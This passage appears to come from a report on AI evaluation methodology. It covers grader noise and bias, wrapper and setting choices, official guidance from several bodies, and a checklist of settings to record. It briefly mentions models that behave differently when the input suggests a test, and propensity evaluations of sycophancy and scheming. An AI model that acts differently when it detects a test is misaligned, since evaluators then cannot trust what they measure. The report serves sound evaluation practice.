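A grader's temperature seems to matter less for average scores than for single verdicts. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite answers to be more or less sycophantic, producing seven levels of sycophancy, and had a grader score the answers at three temperatures. The correlation between the grader's average score and the intended level stayed at about 0.88, while the variance of repeated scores for the same answer grew tenfold. An evaluator using the noisiest setting would have to average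 about ten verdicts to match the precision of one at the most stable setting.

A low temperature makes a grader more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Grading errors distort a comparison most when they depend on the model or the wrapper. Suppose two models both behave safely 80% of the time, and the grader passes 95% of safe answers from each. If it also passes 10% of the first model's unsafe answers, that model's measured rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%. If the second model writes in a formal tone that leads the grader to pass 30% of its unsafe answers, its measured rate is 82%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the grader's errors. A role prompt that makes one model more formal could have the same effect.

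Evaluators should have people check a sample of answers from every combination of model and wrapper, because a single pooled sample can hide differences in the automated grader's errors between combinations. They can also use the checks to correct the grader's scores, a method called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the grader's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and grader verdicts (human minus grader) on the checked sample. If the grader passes 82% of all answers, and people pass 3 percentage points fewer than the grader does in the sample, the corrected estimate is 79%.

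### Identical settings or each developer's own

Evaluators disagree about whether to run every model with the same settings or each with those its developer recommends. Identical settings remove the wrapper's average effect from the comparison, so nobody can raise one model's score by tuning its prompt. They don't remove the interaction between wrapper and model, because the same setting can affect some models differently from others. If every model ran at a temperature of 0, for example, Gemini 3 would be in a range that Google warns may cause looping, and a worse result for Gemini would partly reflect how badly the setting suits it.

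Settings with the same name can also differ between models. Chat templates format the same instruction differently, and "medium" reasoning effort can mean different amounts of reasoning. Several developers have withdrawn sampling controls, so using identical settings is now sometimes impossible.

Recommended settings allow a fair test of what each model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from institutes in nine countries and the European Union, notes that testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it reveals little about the model's potential. But developers also choose these settings with scores in mind, and some put far more work into tuning them than others, so the comparison measures the tuning as well as the model.

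In the notation above, a comparison of tuned models estimates

max_w s(A, w) − max_w s(B, w)

In the example, each model scores highest without a wrapper, where A leads by 10 points. For a safety evaluation, each model's worst wrapper may matter more, since a failure in any product can cause harm. With the worst wrappers, B leads by 78% to 70%. The case for testing with recommended settings is therefore much stronger for ability than for safe behaviour.

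Searching for the best wrapper also inflates scores, because the winner's score is partly luck. The Network recommends tuning on separate questions from those used for the reported score. It suggests starting with two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages. Dividing a 500-question benchmark this way leaves only 100 to 150 questions for the final score, about as few as in ISED's example, where the confidence interval was 15 points wide. Evaluators who tune should also give every model the same number of attempts.

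The choice of setup changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, by 29.7 points. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the test's organiser, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%, higher than Astra's 70.3%.

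Claude leads by 8.7 points on the standard setup, but GPT leads by 21 if its best score is compared with Claude's score on the standard setup. Neither figure shows which model would do better if setups were adapted to both with equal care. Finding out would require a score for Claude in an adapted setup.

GPT's 100% score shows that the model can solve the test with suitable support, which matters when assessing the most it could do. Its 70.3% score is fairer for comparing models that people will use in one common setup. A report that gives only one score, without describing the setup, will mislead some readers.

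### What official bodies ask evaluators to fix and report

The Network wants evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model in every evaluation. Prompts and sampling settings need to match only as far as the evaluation's goal requires. An evaluator testing what a model can do may adapt them, but has to document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

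UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guidance dates from July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as sycophancy or scheming. The advice to find the prompt that works best doesn't carry over to these evaluations, because a prompt that minimises sycophancy shows how well a developer can suppress it, and users may still encounter it under other prompts.

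The Network also warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with the wrong chat template or reduced precision. It recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This check is sensible, but the developer's scores also depend on a wrapper. On ARC-AGI-3, a researcher who expected GPT-6.2 Astra to score 100% and got 70% on the standard setup might wrongly suspect that the model was degraded.

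The Network also warns about models that behave differently when the input suggests a test. A wrapper can supply such a hint, for instance through an artificial scenario in the system prompt. A crossed design that includes wrappers with and without the hint would show how much the hint changes each model's behavior. The Network points out that a model may have detected a test even if its output doesn't mention one.

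ISED concentrates on reporting. It asks evaluators to state the model version, temperature, system and user prompts, and the prompt and version of any model used as a judge. It also asks them to include confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclose their relationship with the developer. It advises withholding some material, such as jailbreak prompts and part of the test set, since publishing test questions lets developers train on them. Withholding prompts can make a result harder to reproduce, because their exact wording may have produced it. ISED therefore recommends sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as governments.

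NIST has worked on the same subject for longer. It released the first public draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST had listed no final version among its updates by early December. Like the Network's guidance, the draft concentrates on ability. The guidance builds on the draft and adopts three of its principles: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. Under the draft, evaluators should also state their uncertainty and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*.

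These principles can conflict, because the most comparable test uses the same plain wrapper for every model, while the most realistic test uses each product's own wrapper. A crossed design that includes both kinds of wrapper satisfies both principles but requires more runs.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for evaluations but does not specify settings. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A comparison between models is internally valid if the difference in results comes from the models and not from something else that varied with them, so evaluators need shared wrappers and same-model controls. It is externally valid if the result holds outside the test, so they also need wrappers like those in use.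 Other evaluators can reproduce a result only if they know the settings.

Varying a setting is much more informative than only reporting it. If an evaluator publishes the system prompt with a score of 70%, readers know which prompt was used, but they can't tell whether the model would have scored 72% or 90% without it.

### Settings to record

The checklist below combines the items that the Network and ISED list with other settings that have changed results in published comparisons.

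| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target | Bare model, average over wrappers or one product; the wrappers and their weights; any equivalence margin, with the date of the decision |
| Model | Exact identifier and version; date and time of each run; a digest of the weights if they are public |
| Provider | Company and endpoint; whether a router could choose another provider; stated precision and context length |
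| System prompt | Full text; whether it was in the system or user message; any default text |
| Chat template | Version; special tokens; whether it inserts a date |
| Input tokens | Number billed for each request and number expected |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, penalties, seed and length limit; any setting the service rejected or ignored |
| Reasoning | On or off; effort level; token budget |
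| Retrieval and tools | Version of the index or date of the search; number and order of passages; the retrieved text; available tools |
| Safeguards | Filters on or off; any jailbreak used; how blocked responses were scored |
| Questions | Source and number; task framing; order of answer options; earlier turns of the conversation |
| Tuning | Settings tried for each model; number of attempts; which questions were used |
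| Repeats | Runs per question; order of calls; how repeated results were combined |
| Grader | Model and version; system prompt and rubric; temperature; order of answers; agreement with people for each model and wrapper |
| Results | Score for every combination of model and wrapper; confidence intervals for the differences; same-model controls; complete logs; version of the evaluation code |
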